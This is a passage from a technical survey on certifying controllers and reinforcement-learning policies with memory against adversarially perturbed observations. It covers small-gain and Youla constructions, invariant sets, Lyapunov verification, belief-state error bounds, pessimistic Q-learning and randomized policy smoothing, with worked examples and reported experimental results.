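A gain limit can restore contraction in the last row, and it also handles errors in the model. Suppose the true plant is s_{t+1} = 0.6 s_t + a_t, but the observer still uses 0.5. The estimation error becomes e_{t+1} = 0.5 e_t + 0.1 s_t, so the actions affect the surprises again. The gain from corrections to surprises is 0.5 and the network's gain is 2k, so their product, k, must stay below 1. If the network receives the raw observations instead, the plant's full gain of 2.5 applies, and the same condition requires 5k < 1. A network that reacts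 to surprises can have five times as high a gain because the observer already accounts for most of the actions' effect.

The advantage was larger in a test by Barbara and colleagues on a linearised cart-pole whose pole weighed between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. They used the same form of filter in both designs to vary the permitted gain with frequency. The small-gain condition allowed about 230 times as much gain for a network that received surprises as for one that received the measurements. The surprise-based network performed almost as well as the best fixed linear controller that knows the true mass, while the measurement-based network performed much worse.

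They also trained LSTMs that added corrections to the base controller without any stability condition. These did well for most masses but became unstable for light poles in runs several times longer than those in training. In a linear control problem with training runs of 100 seconds, unconstrained recurrent corrections also appeared stable for that long but diverged later. Tests no longer than the training runs can therefore miss an instability.

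### Attacks on a magnet and a pendulum

In 2023 experiments, Barbara and colleagues tested the construction against perturbed measurements on two tasks. In the first, an electromagnet had to hold a ball at a height of 5 cm. The controller measured the ball's position and the coil current but not the velocity. In the second, a motor turned a horizontal arm to swing up and balance a pendulum hanging from its end. The controller measured only the angles of the arm and the pendulum. Each run lasted 100 samples.

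Barbara and colleagues compared recurrent equilibrium networks that received surprises with an LSTM of similar size that received the measurements directly. All added their output to that of the same base controller. Some equilibrium networks had only the contraction guarantee, while others also had a gain limit of 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 for the magnet and 25, 50, 100 or 200 for the pendulum. Each design was trained from six random starting points.

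On clean runs, all the learned policies improved on the base controller. The best matched a predictive controller that uses a model of the plant to re-optimise its plan at every step. The contracting network without a gain limit performed better than the LSTM on the magnet task and slightly worse on the pendulum. The stability guarantee therefore reduced performance little or not at all, but the gain limits did reduce it, and tighter limits gave worse final results. Networks trained without a base controller took much longer to train and ended up worse than the base controller alone.

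The attack used gradient descent over a moving window of ten samples to choose errors to add to the measurements. An attack counted as critical if it shifted the ball's average position by more than 1 cm, or the pendulum's average angle by more than 30 degrees from vertical. Attacks generally had to be larger to reach these thresholds on networks with tighter gain limits. The base controller and the LSTM were highly sensitive on the pendulum, possibly because it can move chaotically and is hard to recover once disturbed.

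Tightening the limit did not always improve robustness. The pendulum policy with a limit of 25 was less robust than some with looser limits, probably because a network with a very low gain can barely correct the base controller, which was fragile. The limit applies only to the network, so it cannot remove a weakness in the observer or the base controller.

These results are not a certificate, since an attacker who plans more than ten samples ahead might do more damage. The theorem doesn't provide one either, because it covers neither attacks on the measurements nor the random noise in the experiments. The pendulum's base controller also switches between two control laws at 30 degrees, which violates the assumption of limited slopes unless the laws agree there.

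### Agile flight

In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, Pries and Ryll (2025) flew a real quadrotor using the same construction, adding a recurrent equilibrium network to a standard flight controller. The network receives the planned path and the difference between the measured state and the state that a flight model predicted one step earlier.

The simulations covered 30 paths with an external force of 15 newtons, about twice the drone's weight. The average position error was 0.34 m with the network, 0.65 m with the standard controller alone and 0.71 m with predictive control. The crash rates were 3%, 7% and 27%, respectively. When the drone was 30% heavier than in its model, it never crashed with the network, but crashed in 7% of runs with the standard controller and 10% with predictive control. In a real flight through strong wind, the drone also followed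 a racing path more closely with the network than with either of the other two methods.

The paper claims "universal stability guarantees", but its argument requires an exact model and full knowledge of the state. If the model has the wrong mass or omits drag, the surprises depend on the actions, and Pries and Ryll note that the network then needs a gain limit. The simulated controllers received the true state, and the real flight took place in an arena with accurate position measurements. The experiments therefore show resistance to wind and model errors but do not show resistance to false observations.

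### Invariant sets under lasting perturbations

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) certifies a memoryless policy against an adversary that perturbs every observation over an infinite horizon, with a separate bound on the perturbation to each entry. The plant must be linear except for a bounded modelling error.

The method searches for a limit Y on the observations and a limit U on the actions that meet two conditions. An ordinary network verifier must prove that observations within Y lead to actions within U, and a calculation on the linear plant must show that actions within U, together with the worst perturbations, keep the observations within Y. If both conditions hold, a run that starts at rest never leaves these limits, so the method has found an invariant set.

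This can work where small gain fails. Let the plant be s_{t+1} = 0.5 s_t + a_t again, and let the action equal the observation, clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3. The policy has gain 1 and the plant has gain 2, so their product exceeds the small-gain limit of 1. But no action exceeds 0.3 in magnitude, so a state that starts at 0 stays between −0.6 and 0.6, whatever the adversary does. The loop isn't stable, since even a tiny deviation from 0 grows until the state approaches 0.6 or −0.6. The certificate proves only that the state stays bounded, which may be enough for safety.

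Wang and colleagues tested a cart-pole policy with errors in the measured pole angle. The small-gain method certified errors of up to 0.014 degrees. The invariant-set method allowed errors 5.3 times as large, about 0.07 degrees, while keeping the pole within 0.7 degrees of vertical. The small-gain limit may be too high, because it relies on a sampled estimate of the network's gain that may be too low.

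Random testing badly underestimated how far errors could move the pole. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, a million random steps never moved it more than about 0.07 degrees. An attack designed from the model moved it by 0.44 degrees in 2,500 steps, because it timed the errors to match the loop's natural oscillation.

Wang and colleagues do not cover recurrent policies, but they note that a policy with a fixed window of observations fits their analysis if the plant's state includes the window. By the same reasoning, a linear recurrence could be treated as part of the linear plant, so the verifier would only have to handle the nonlinear layers after it. This would not work for an LSTM or a GRU, because its memory update is nonlinear.

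### Lyapunov functions for learned observers

A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy: it is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the system converges to the target. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller, an observer and a Lyapunov function together and then verify the result. Their observer is

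ŝ_{t+1} = f(ŝ_t, a_t) + φ(ŝ_t, o_t − g(ŝ_t)) − φ(ŝ_t, 0),

where f is the known plant and φ is a neural network. If there is no surprise, the last two terms cancel and the observer simply follows the model. The controller uses both the estimate and the current observation.

The function V depends on the true state and the estimation error, so it preserves the link between plant and memory that separate intervals lose. The verifier chooses a box of possible values and a threshold ρ, and proves for every point in the box with V < ρ that the next point is also in the box and satisfies

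V(next) ≤ (1 − κ) V(current),

where κ is a fixed fraction. The region is then an inductive invariant, so checking one step is enough. If the bounds on the whole box are too loose, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones.

Verification took 94 seconds for Yang and colleagues' pendulum controller, which measures only the angle, and 8.9 hours for their simplified quadrotor, which flies in a vertical plane and senses the ground with six lidar rays. The quadrotor's certified region was tiny, with a volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in the eight dimensions of state and estimation error.

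Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, improved on this by optimising the verifier's bounds during training. Their method splits the box wherever the bounds fail and passes the pieces to the final verifier. For the same quadrotor task, training took two hours and produced 20 million pieces, 94% of them already verified. The final check took 0.8 hours with these pieces, but had not finished after 12 hours without them. The certified region was 164 times larger, which in eight dimensions means that its width less than doubled in each direction. It still filled only about 0.1% of the box.

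Both papers assume correct observations, and the only uncertainty is where the system starts. The proofs do leave some room for perturbations. If a perturbation can raise V by at most c per step, then

V(next) ≤ (1 − κ) V(current) + c,

so V never reaches ρ as long as c < κρ and the perturbed steps stay inside the box. Neither paper calculates such a c. Dimension is the more serious obstacle for recurrent policies. The quadrotor's memory is an estimate of four numbers, and splitting a box becomes impractical well before the 128 entries of a modest recurrent network.

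### Requirements on the plant model

Every method here requires some knowledge of the plant, but the amount varies:

| Method | Memory in the policy | Knowledge of the plant | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | Any network with a known gain | A bound on the gain of a stable plant | Deviation from the nominal run |
| Youla construction | Observer and contracting network | Exact equations and a proven base controller | Convergence of runs, or a tube under disturbances |
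| Youla with a gain limit | Observer and contracting network | Approximate equations and a bound on how actions affect surprises | Deviation from the nominal run |
| Invariant set | None, or a fixed window | A linear model and a bound on its error | Size of states, observations and actions |
| Lyapunov function | Learned observer | Exact equations in a few dimensions | Convergence from a certified region |

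The bound on model error is often the least reliable part of the guarantee. In one test, Wang and colleagues learned a cart-pole model from 100 short episodes of random actions and estimated its error by repeatedly resampling the data. The certificate was nearly as strong as one computed with the true linear model, but it holds only if the error stays within the estimated limits. That is likely but not certain, and the policy may visit states that random actions seldom reach.

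Camera images are harder still, because all the methods that use a model need an equation for what the agent observes in each state. For six lidar rays the equation is simple geometry, but for a camera it would have to describe the whole scene. Yang and colleagues leave images and point clouds to future work.

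## Belief states computed from perturbed observations

An agent that has a model of its environment can compute its memory instead of learning it. The observers in the previous section carry a single estimate of the true state, whereas a belief state gives every possible state a probability. Each update has two steps. The agent first predicts where the state has moved, using the transition probabilities T, and then weights each state by O(o_t | s), the probability of the new observation in that state:

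p_t(s) = Σ_u T(s | u, a_{t-1}) b_{t-1}(u)

b_t(s) = O(o_t | s) p_t(s) / Σ_u O(o_t | u) p_t(u).

If an adversary replaces o_t with o_t + δ_t, the agent correctly computes the posterior for the perturbed observation instead of the true one, and its next update starts from that posterior.

### The shift in log-odds

With two states, A and B, the belief reduces to one number, the log-odds ℓ_t = ln(b_t(A)/b_t(B)). The rescaling cancels, so an observation simply adds its log-likelihood ratio to the predicted log-odds:

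λ(o) = ln(O(o | A)/O(o | B)).

A perturbation therefore shifts the log-odds by λ(o + δ) − λ(o), whatever the agent believed before. Suppose a sensor's readings average 0.5 in state A and −0.5 in state B, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Then λ(o) = o, and a reading that is 0.2 too high shifts the log-odds by 0.2. If the sensor is more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then λ(o) = 4o and the same error shifts the log-odds by 0.8, because the agent gives each reading more weight.

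If the state never changes, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and the shifts add up. After 20 readings that are each 0.2 too high, the log-odds are off by 4 and the odds by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For example, an agent would give A a probability of 88% when the correct value is 12%.

Now let the state switch with probability 0.1 before each reading. The prediction step turns a probability p for state A into 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which pulls it towards one half. In terms of log-odds, the slope of this step is

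0.8/(0.82 + 0.18 cosh ℓ),

which is largest at ℓ = 0, where it equals 0.8. An old shift therefore keeps at most 80% of its size at each step, and the total shift d_t satisfies d_t ≤ 0.8 d_{t-1} + 0.2. It never exceeds 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, so the odds are never off by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. Confident beliefs forget faster. At a probability of 95%, a small shift keeps only 32% of its size.

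For a general switching probability q, the factor is 1 − 2q:

| Switching probability | Old shift kept, at most | Shift after 20 steps, at most | Limit for any number of steps | Largest factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 | none | none |
| 0.01 | 98% | 3.3 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.8 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.99 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

These limits give sequence certificates. If the agent bases its action on which state is more likely and the switching probability is 0.1, no attack of this size can change an action while the nominal belief in the more likely state is above 73%. If the state never changes, that belief must be above 98.2% after 20 steps, and the threshold keeps rising with more steps. At a switching probability of 0.01, the limit of 10 is useless because the prediction step already keeps the log-odds between −4.6 and 4.6.

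All of this requires a bound on how far one perturbation can shift λ. For a sensor that reports the correct state 90% of the time, replacing one report with the other shifts the log-odds by 4.4. If the model assigns an observation zero probability in the true state, the shift is infinite. In the T-maze with a perfectly reliable signal, one false signal gives the true side a probability of 0, and no later observation can raise it. A designer can prevent this by assuming that, say, 1% of signals are wrong, in which case one signal moves the log-odds by only 4.6.

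### More than two states

With many states, the natural distance between two beliefs is the largest difference in log-odds over all pairs of states. An observation that both beliefs share leaves this distance unchanged, and a perturbed one adds at most c, the largest shift it can cause for any pair. Birkhoff's contraction theorem, a classical result on positive matrices, gives the factor by which the prediction step shrinks the distance. Let R be the largest value of

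T(k | i) T(l | j) / (T(l | i) T(k | j))

over all choices of the states i, j, k and l. The factor is τ = (√R − 1)/(√R + 1), and the distance never exceeds c/(1 − τ). In the two-state example, R = 0.9²/0.1² = 81, so τ is again 0.8. If the transitions depend on the action, the largest R over all actions counts.

This bound holds for every sequence of observations, including any that an adversary chooses. However, it is vacuous in most environments because some transitions are impossible. For example, a robot on a grid cannot jump to the far corner, so R is infinite and τ is 1.

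### When beliefs forget errors

Filter stability means that two beliefs with different starting points converge when updated with the same observations. Most theorems about it assume weaker conditions than the bound above, but they prove convergence on average instead of for every sequence.

One group of results relies on random transitions. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, a paper first presented in 1998, wanted to track large systems with simplified beliefs and had to show that the errors from simplifying would not build up. They define a minimal mixing rate m. For two starting states, add up the probability that their next-state distributions have in common, and take the smallest total over all pairs:

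m = min over i, j of Σ_k min(T(k | i), T(k | j)).

They prove that one transition multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs, D(b‖b') = Σ b(s) ln(b(s)/b'(s)), by at most 1 − m, where m is the mixing rate. In the two-state example m is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the factor is again 0.8. Unlike R, the mixing rate can be useful when some transitions are impossible, as long as any two states share a likely successor.

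A second group relies on informative observations. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, studied how errors accumulate when the model is slightly wrong and the initial belief is unknown. Their bound uses a number that Even-Dar and colleagues call the value of observation, which is 1 if the agent observes the full state and 0 if it observes nothing. In later notation, it is the largest v for which

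‖O b − O b'‖₁ ≥ v ‖b − b'‖₁

for all beliefs b and b', where O b is the distribution of observations that belief b predicts. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has v = 1/2.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) proved in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that this condition alone makes the effect of the initial belief shrink exponentially fast. With S states, the expected distance between the true belief and one that started from equal probabilities is at most (1 − v⁴)^t S after t steps. For ten states and v = 1/2, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 107 steps. The theorem holds for any transitions, even if the state never changes. This matters for agents because a mixing condition has to hold for every action, and some actions may have perfectly predictable effects.

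The proof starts from the identity that an observation reduces the relative entropy between two beliefs, on average, by exactly the relative entropy between the observations they predict. If v is positive, different beliefs predict different observations, so the reduction is positive. This argument alone gives only a polynomial rate. Golowich and colleagues reach the exponential rate by also using how much the relative entropy varies from one observation to another.

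The T-maze meets neither condition. The reward never changes sides, so m is 0, and the corridor cells look the same whichever side the reward is on, so v is 0 there. An error in the belief therefore persists all the way to the junction.

According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), efficient planning does not require the belief state to forget old observations. The paper calls an environment ρ-decodable if some rule can guess the state from a single observation and be right with probability at least ρ in every state. For example, if at most four states can produce each observation, guessing among them gives ρ = 1/4. Over about ln(1/p)/ρ steps, at least one guess is right with probability 1 − p. The planner has no way to identify the correct guesses, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last one. The exact belief may still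 depend on the entire history. The paper also constructs an environment whose observations are informative by a closely related measure, based on Euclidean distance, but in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states. The existence of a fast planner is therefore not evidence that the effects of old perturbations fade.

Decodability is also easier to check. A linear program finds the best ρ, whereas computing the best v is NP-hard in the worst case.

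### What the theorems assume about the data

The forgetting theorems hold on average over observations that the environment actually generates. Boyen and Koller's contraction holds for every transition, but for the observation step they prove only that relative entropy does not grow on average. Golowich and colleagues note that particular observations can increase relative entropy.

Suppose the correct belief gives A a probability of 0.99, another belief gives it 0.90, and the sensor names the state correctly 90% of the time. The beliefs differ by 0.09. If the sensor reports A, the difference falls to 0.01. If it reports B, the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.50, and the difference grows to 0.42. A report of B has a probability of only 10.8% under the correct belief, so the average difference falls to 0.055. An adversary that can change the report can produce the unlikely case whenever it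 likes. (The difference in log-odds is 2.4 before and after either report, which is why the bound based on log-odds needs no average.)

Decodability has the same weakness. The probability ρ of a correct guess applies to genuine observations, and an adversary may be able to make the guess wrong at every step.

Stable beliefs can also be wrong. Suppose the state is always A and the agent uses the noisy sensor with averages of 0.5 and −0.5. Clean readings raise the log-odds of A by 0.5 per step on average. An adversary that lowers every reading by 0.2 reduces this to 0.3. After 20 readings, the agent considers B more likely in 9% of runs instead of 1.3%, but it will eventually settle on A. If the adversary lowers every reading by 0.6, the log-odds fall by 0.1 per step on average and are around −100 after 1,000 readings. Two agents with different initial beliefs would soon agree, as filter stability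 requires, but both would become almost certain that the state is B.

A model with slightly wrong probabilities, as studied by Even-Dar and colleagues, resembles an attack more closely than a wrong initial belief does. But an adversary can also adapt its errors to the run, for instance by waiting until the belief is near a decision threshold.

### Sets of beliefs and corrupted sensors

An agent that knows the perturbation budget can account for it in its decisions. In the example with a switching probability of 0.1, the log-odds that clean readings would have given are always within 1 of the computed value. If the agent computes a probability of 0.60 for A, the clean value lies between 0.36 and 0.80. Suppose acting pays 1 in state A and −1 in state B, while waiting pays 0. The expected reward for acting is 0.20 under the computed belief but ranges from −0.29 to 0.61 over the interval, so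 an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward waits.

A robust partially observable decision process generalises this idea by replacing the single set of observation probabilities, and sometimes the transition probabilities, with a set of permitted alternatives. The agent maximises its return under the worst of them. The number of beliefs to consider can multiply with each new observation, reaching about a million after 20 steps with only two alternatives per step. A practical method therefore has to enclose the beliefs in a simpler set, as a verifier does with the reachable hidden states of a network.

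Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, consider noise with fixed but unknown probabilities. They prove that a policy which takes the same action in every state loses no return to any such noise. Such a policy can still earn a low return, so their training method first requires a near-optimal return and only then looks for robustness. Their policies are memoryless, so they keep no belief state.

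A different kind of adversary changes a few sensors by any amount and leaves the rest alone. If at most k sensors are corrupted, 2k + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity are enough to bound the error by taking the median. The median lies between two uncorrupted readings, so if those are off by at most 0.1 m, the median is too. A Bayesian update that treats every sensor as reliable has no such guarantee, since one extreme reading can outweigh the rest. When the sensors measure different things, the agent has to combine readings over time. It can always recover the state only if the readings would still determine it after removing any 2k sensors. Otherwise two different states could produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors, and the adversary could hide the difference by corrupting k of the removed sensors in one case and the other k in the other.

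### Tracking the set of possible states

In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) keep a set M_t of states that could be the true one, without assigning them probabilities. They assume that the agent would observe the full state without an attack. The first set contains every state within ε of the first reading. After each action, the agent replaces the set with all states the action could lead to from states in the set, then removes those more than ε away from the new reading.

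For example, a cart's position readings may be off by up to 1 m. A reading of 5.0 m means the cart is between 4 and 6 m. If it then moves forward 1.9 to 2.1 m, it must be between 5.9 and 8.1 m. If the next reading is 8.4 m, the cart must be at 7.4 m or beyond, so it is between 7.4 and 8.1 m. This range is 0.7 m wide, compared with 2 m from the second reading alone.

The set always contains the true state as long as the adversary stays within the budget and the agent knows which transitions are possible. This is proven even for adaptive adversaries, and errors do not accumulate as they do in log-odds. But history helps only if the adversary's errors vary. If every reading is 0.8 m too high, the readings are consistent with each other and the range stays at 2 m. If the adversary exceeds the budget, the set may become empty, which reveals the attack, or it may exclude the true state without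 warning.

The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case value over the set, max_a min_{s in M} Q(s, a). Suppose a robot may be in either of two cells. Driving forward is worth 10 in the first cell and −100 in the second, where there is a pit, while waiting is worth 5 in the first and 4 in the second. The robot waits, because the worst case is 4 for waiting and −100 for driving. If its history rules out the second cell, it drives, so a smaller set reduces the value lost to pessimism.

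Sun and Zheng prove a bound on the loss for a simpler version without history, in which the set always contains every state within ε of the current reading. In the long run, the gap between the values under attack and the best values without one is at most

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² × 2εγ (l_r + l_p |S| R_max/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor, |S| is the number of states, R_max is the largest reward, and l_r and l_p limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities change between nearby states. The factor 2ε arises because the worst state the agent considers can be that far from the true one. The bound is very loose. With ε = 0.01, l_r = 1 and no contribution from the transitions at all, it is 3.4 for γ = 0.9 and 394 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values themselves cannot exceed 10 and 100.

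### Learned beliefs as an empirical defence

Exact sets are impractical in large state spaces, so Sun and Zheng's BP-DQN replaces them with the output of a recurrent particle filter network. This network keeps several weighted hidden states and turns each into a guess at the true state. Sun and Zheng train it on runs with random actions and random attacks. The guesses are not guaranteed to include the true state, so the proof for exact sets does not apply.

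In a small continuous grid world, an adversary could shift the observed position by up to 0.5. The table gives average rewards over ten episodes under three attacks. PGD follows gradients to lower the value of the chosen action, MinBest makes the best action less likely, and PA-AD learns its attack by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 157 | −53 | 98 | −36 |
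| DQN trained for stable actions (Zhang and colleagues) | 21 | −100 | −100 | −68 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177 |

Under PGD, pessimism without the learned belief scored −71, and the learned belief without pessimism scored 46. Both parts seem to matter here, although the results vary widely between episodes. For example, the MinBest average of 114 has a standard deviation of 114.

For Atari games, Sun and Zheng replace the recurrent belief with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. In Pong, with pixel changes of up to 15/255, the diffusion model combined with pessimism scored 19.3 under PA-AD, while the agent trained for stable actions scored −20. Without pessimism, the diffusion model still scored 18.8, so pessimism added little. This defence cleans up the current input but does not track a belief over time. It works because pixel noise produces images that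 the game could never show. An attack that produced a plausible but false image would remove that advantage.

Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that exploits or manipulates the agent's belief. Until someone tests such an attack, the scores show resistance to three known attacks but do not give a lower bound on the return.

### A safety certificate based on the true state

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022; not the team behind CROP) gives a proof for policies that estimate the state from images. One network estimates the state, and a second chooses an action from the estimate. A simulator supplies the true states used to train the first network. After training, the policy receives only images.

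The verifier starts from a known initial state and builds a tree of possible runs:

1. It bounds the estimates that the first network can produce when the image is perturbed by at most ε.
2. It bounds the action scores over all these estimates and keeps every action that could have the highest score.
3. It simulates each of these actions from the true state and repeats the procedure for the states that follow.

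If no branch reaches an unsafe state within the chosen horizon, ε is certified, and the verifier tries a larger value. The certificate is sound as long as step 2 never misses an action. The verifier checks safety using the simulated true state, so a wrong estimate cannot cause it to miss a collision.

In simulated driving, Wu and colleagues certified up to 15 steps. The verifier explored less than 0.01% of the possible tree for 10 steps and less than 0.001% for 15, because most perturbations could cause only one or two actions. Only networks trained with guaranteed bounds had meaningful certified budgets. Networks trained normally or on attacked images had almost no certified safety.

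The proof requires a deterministic environment and a simulator that matches it. The policy in the experiments uses only the latest image. Wu and colleagues call the extension to a finite history straightforward, which is reasonable for a few frames if step 1 lets all of them vary together. For a recurrent policy, each branch would also have to store the set of hidden states that perturbations could have produced along it. Loose bounds on that set would add branches to the tree for actions that the adversary cannot cause.

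### Linear recurrences as filters

Most agents have no model from which to compute a belief, but a trained recurrent network may learn something similar. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, compare linear recurrences with the belief update in logarithmic form. Leaving out the rescaling gives

w_t = ln(T exp(w_{t-1})) + ln O(o_t | ·),

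with one entry of w_t for each state. The difference between two entries is their log-odds.

The first term is generally nonlinear. But if every state has exactly one successor and no two states have the same successor, T only rearranges the entries, and the term becomes T w_{t-1}. A linear recurrence whose input layer computes the logarithms of the observation probabilities then reproduces the belief exactly. All eigenvalues of its matrix have absolute value 1, so the effect of earlier inputs never decays, and perturbations add up as in the example with a constant state.

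For transitions that are irregular with a small probability q, Zhao and colleagues propose a leaky version:

w_t = (1 − r) P w_{t-1} + r ln O(o_t | ·),

where P is the regular rearrangement and r is the leak rate. If r is proportional to 1/ln(1/q), the filter misidentifies the current state with a long-run probability of order q ln(1/q), the same order as the best possible filter. In their two-state test they used r = 0.7/ln(1/q), which is 0.15 for q = 0.01.

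The leaky filter is a contracting network with rate α = 1 − r, so the earlier bound for such networks applies, although Zhao and colleagues do not consider an adversary. If each perturbation shifts the log-likelihood ratio by at most 0.2, the difference between two entries shifts by at most 0.2r/(1 − α) = 0.2, for any leak rate. This is below the limit of 1 for the exact belief, but the leaky filter's nominal difference is also smaller, averaging only 0.5 with the noisy sensor and a lasting state A.

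The attack also delays the response to a real change. With r = 0.05, the average difference changes sign about 14 steps after the state switches from A to B, or about 24 steps after if the attack makes every reading 0.2 too high.

Zhao and colleagues also trained agents on a ring of 12 positions with four beacons, where each move has a 5% chance of overshooting and a 5% chance of slipping. The exact belief gave the best returns and the leaky filter came close, both using known probabilities. A standard linear recurrent layer trained from scratch needed 256 hidden entries to match a trainable version of the leaky filter with 12, and it still did worse than the filter with known probabilities. The theory therefore establishes what linear recurrences can represent, but training may find quite different weights, so a certificate for a trained agent has to use its actual weights.

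The analysis helps explain why the linear recurrent agents of Wang, He and colleagues retained the effect of a noisy frame for so long. In a predictable environment, old observations remain informative, so a good linear filter needs eigenvalues close to 1 in absolute value, which also preserve old errors.

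## Random smoothing over whole episodes

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds random noise to every observation and derives a guarantee from the returns of many ordinary episodes. It treats the agent and its environment as a black box, so it needs neither the policy's weights nor a model of the environment. Bound propagation, contraction proofs and belief updates each require at least one of these.

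At each step, the agent draws a noise vector n_t whose entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It acts on o_t + n_t, or on o_t + δ_t + n_t under attack. The agent needs only one draw per step, which adds almost no computation.

Suppose the noisy agent reaches a certain return with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. Against any adversary with a total Euclidean budget B, it still reaches that return with probability at least

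Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. With B = σ, the certified probability is Φ(1.33), or about 0.91.

| Probability without attack | Certified at B = σ | At B = 2σ | At B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

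### Adversaries that react to the noise

Researchers first used smoothing for image classifiers. The noisy input follows a normal distribution centred on the clean image or, under attack, on the perturbed one. Both distributions have the same shape and their centres are at most B apart, so their overlap limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. If the adversary fixes all its perturbations in advance, the same proof works for a whole episode by treating its observations as one long image.

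This proof fails against an adaptive adversary because the agent's actions reveal something about its noise. For example, the adversary might wait for the first action and attack the second observation only if the first noise vector seems to have misled the agent. The mean of the second noisy observation then depends on the first noise vector, so the episode's noisy observations, taken together, no longer follow a normal distribution.

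Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula holds anyway. Their argument has four steps:

1. They replace an adversary that makes random choices with a deterministic one. Some fixed set of choices must be at least as bad for the agent as the random average.
2. They take a complete record of an episode, including states, observations, actions and the offsets η_t = δ_t + n_t, and divide its probability density under attack by its density without attack. The ratio is the product over all steps of exp((2η_t · δ_t − ‖δ_t‖²)/(2σ²)).
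3. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Among all events with probability p without an attack, the event whose probability falls furthest under attack consists of the records with the lowest ratios.
4. They show that, for this worst event, the adversary might as well spend its whole budget on the first observation.

The last step deals with adaptation. Suppose an adversary near the end of an episode has a budget of 1 left, and uses 0.6 on one observation and the remaining 0.8 on the next. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the combined length of the two perturbations matters, and √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. Using the full 1 on the earlier observation would therefore do as much damage in the worst case. Repeating this argument moves the budget back one step at a time until the adversary uses all of it before it has any noise to react to. The attack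 then shifts one normal variable by B, which gives the formula.

### Why the proof allows a hidden state

The theorem covers recurrent policies because its formal setting allows the agent's and environment's behavior to depend on all earlier states, observations, actions and offsets. Kumar and colleagues state that neither has to be Markovian. A recurrent policy's hidden state, h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t + η_t), is a summary of that history.

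Step 2 removes the policy's internals from the proof. The density of a record is a product of factors that describe how the agent and environment respond to the history and factors that describe how likely each offset is. An agent that receives a particular noisy image responds in the same way whether the offset came from noise alone or partly from an attack. The response factors are therefore the same with and without the adversary, so they cancel, along with the network's weights, its memory and the environment's transition probabilities.

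This cancellation requires every perturbation to reach the agent through a noisy observation. If the adversary could write directly to the hidden state, or if the agent also stored a noise-free copy of each observation, the response factors would no longer match. The hidden state must also start each episode as it did in the test runs, for instance from zero.

In their experiments with stacked frames, Kumar and colleagues add noise to each frame once and reuse the noisy version. The total budget B therefore applies directly to the frames, without the factor of √5 that certificates for stacked inputs incur. If an agent drew new noise each time it reused a frame, it would see the same perturbed frame five times with different noise. Averaging these copies would weaken the noise but not the perturbation, so the certificate would have to use B√5 instead of B.

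### How memory affects the guarantee

Memory still matters because it affects p, the probability of success with noise. In the T-maze, suppose the robot stores the sign of the difference between the two signal entries in the first cell and ignores all later readings. Assume also that noise does not affect how it moves. With σ = 0.3, it turns correctly in 99.1% of episodes. For B = 0.3, the theorem certifies a success rate of at least 91.3%. An adversary that uses its whole budget on the signal lowers the rate to exactly 91.3%, so the bound is tight here.

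The robot that keeps a running total does much worse. It adds up the noise from the first cell and ten corridor cells, so it turns correctly in only 76% of episodes even without an attack. With B = 0.3, the certified rate falls to 39%. This bound is also exact, but the best attack spreads its budget evenly over all eleven steps.

Smoothing therefore doesn't remove the problem of accumulated errors. A memory that adds up perturbations also adds up the smoothing noise, which lowers the policy's performance even without an attack. Training with noise, as Kumar and colleagues do, favors a memory that filters it out.

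### Limits per step

If the perturbation at each of T steps is limited to ε, the total budget is ε√T and the certified probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√T/σ). A total budget of 1 over 200 steps covers a limit of about 0.07 per step. Raising that limit to 0.1 increases the total to 1.41, which lowers the certified probability from 0.91 to 0.82 when σ = 1 and p = 0.99.

How much this conversion loosens the certificate depends on what the robot remembers. Suppose the adversary in the T-maze can shift each entry by up to 0.05 at each of the eleven steps, so that the whole perturbation has length at most 0.23. For the robot that keeps a running total, the certified success rate of 47% equals the true worst case. For the robot that stores only the first signal, the theorem certifies 94%, but the true worst case is 98% because perturbations at the other ten steps have no effect.

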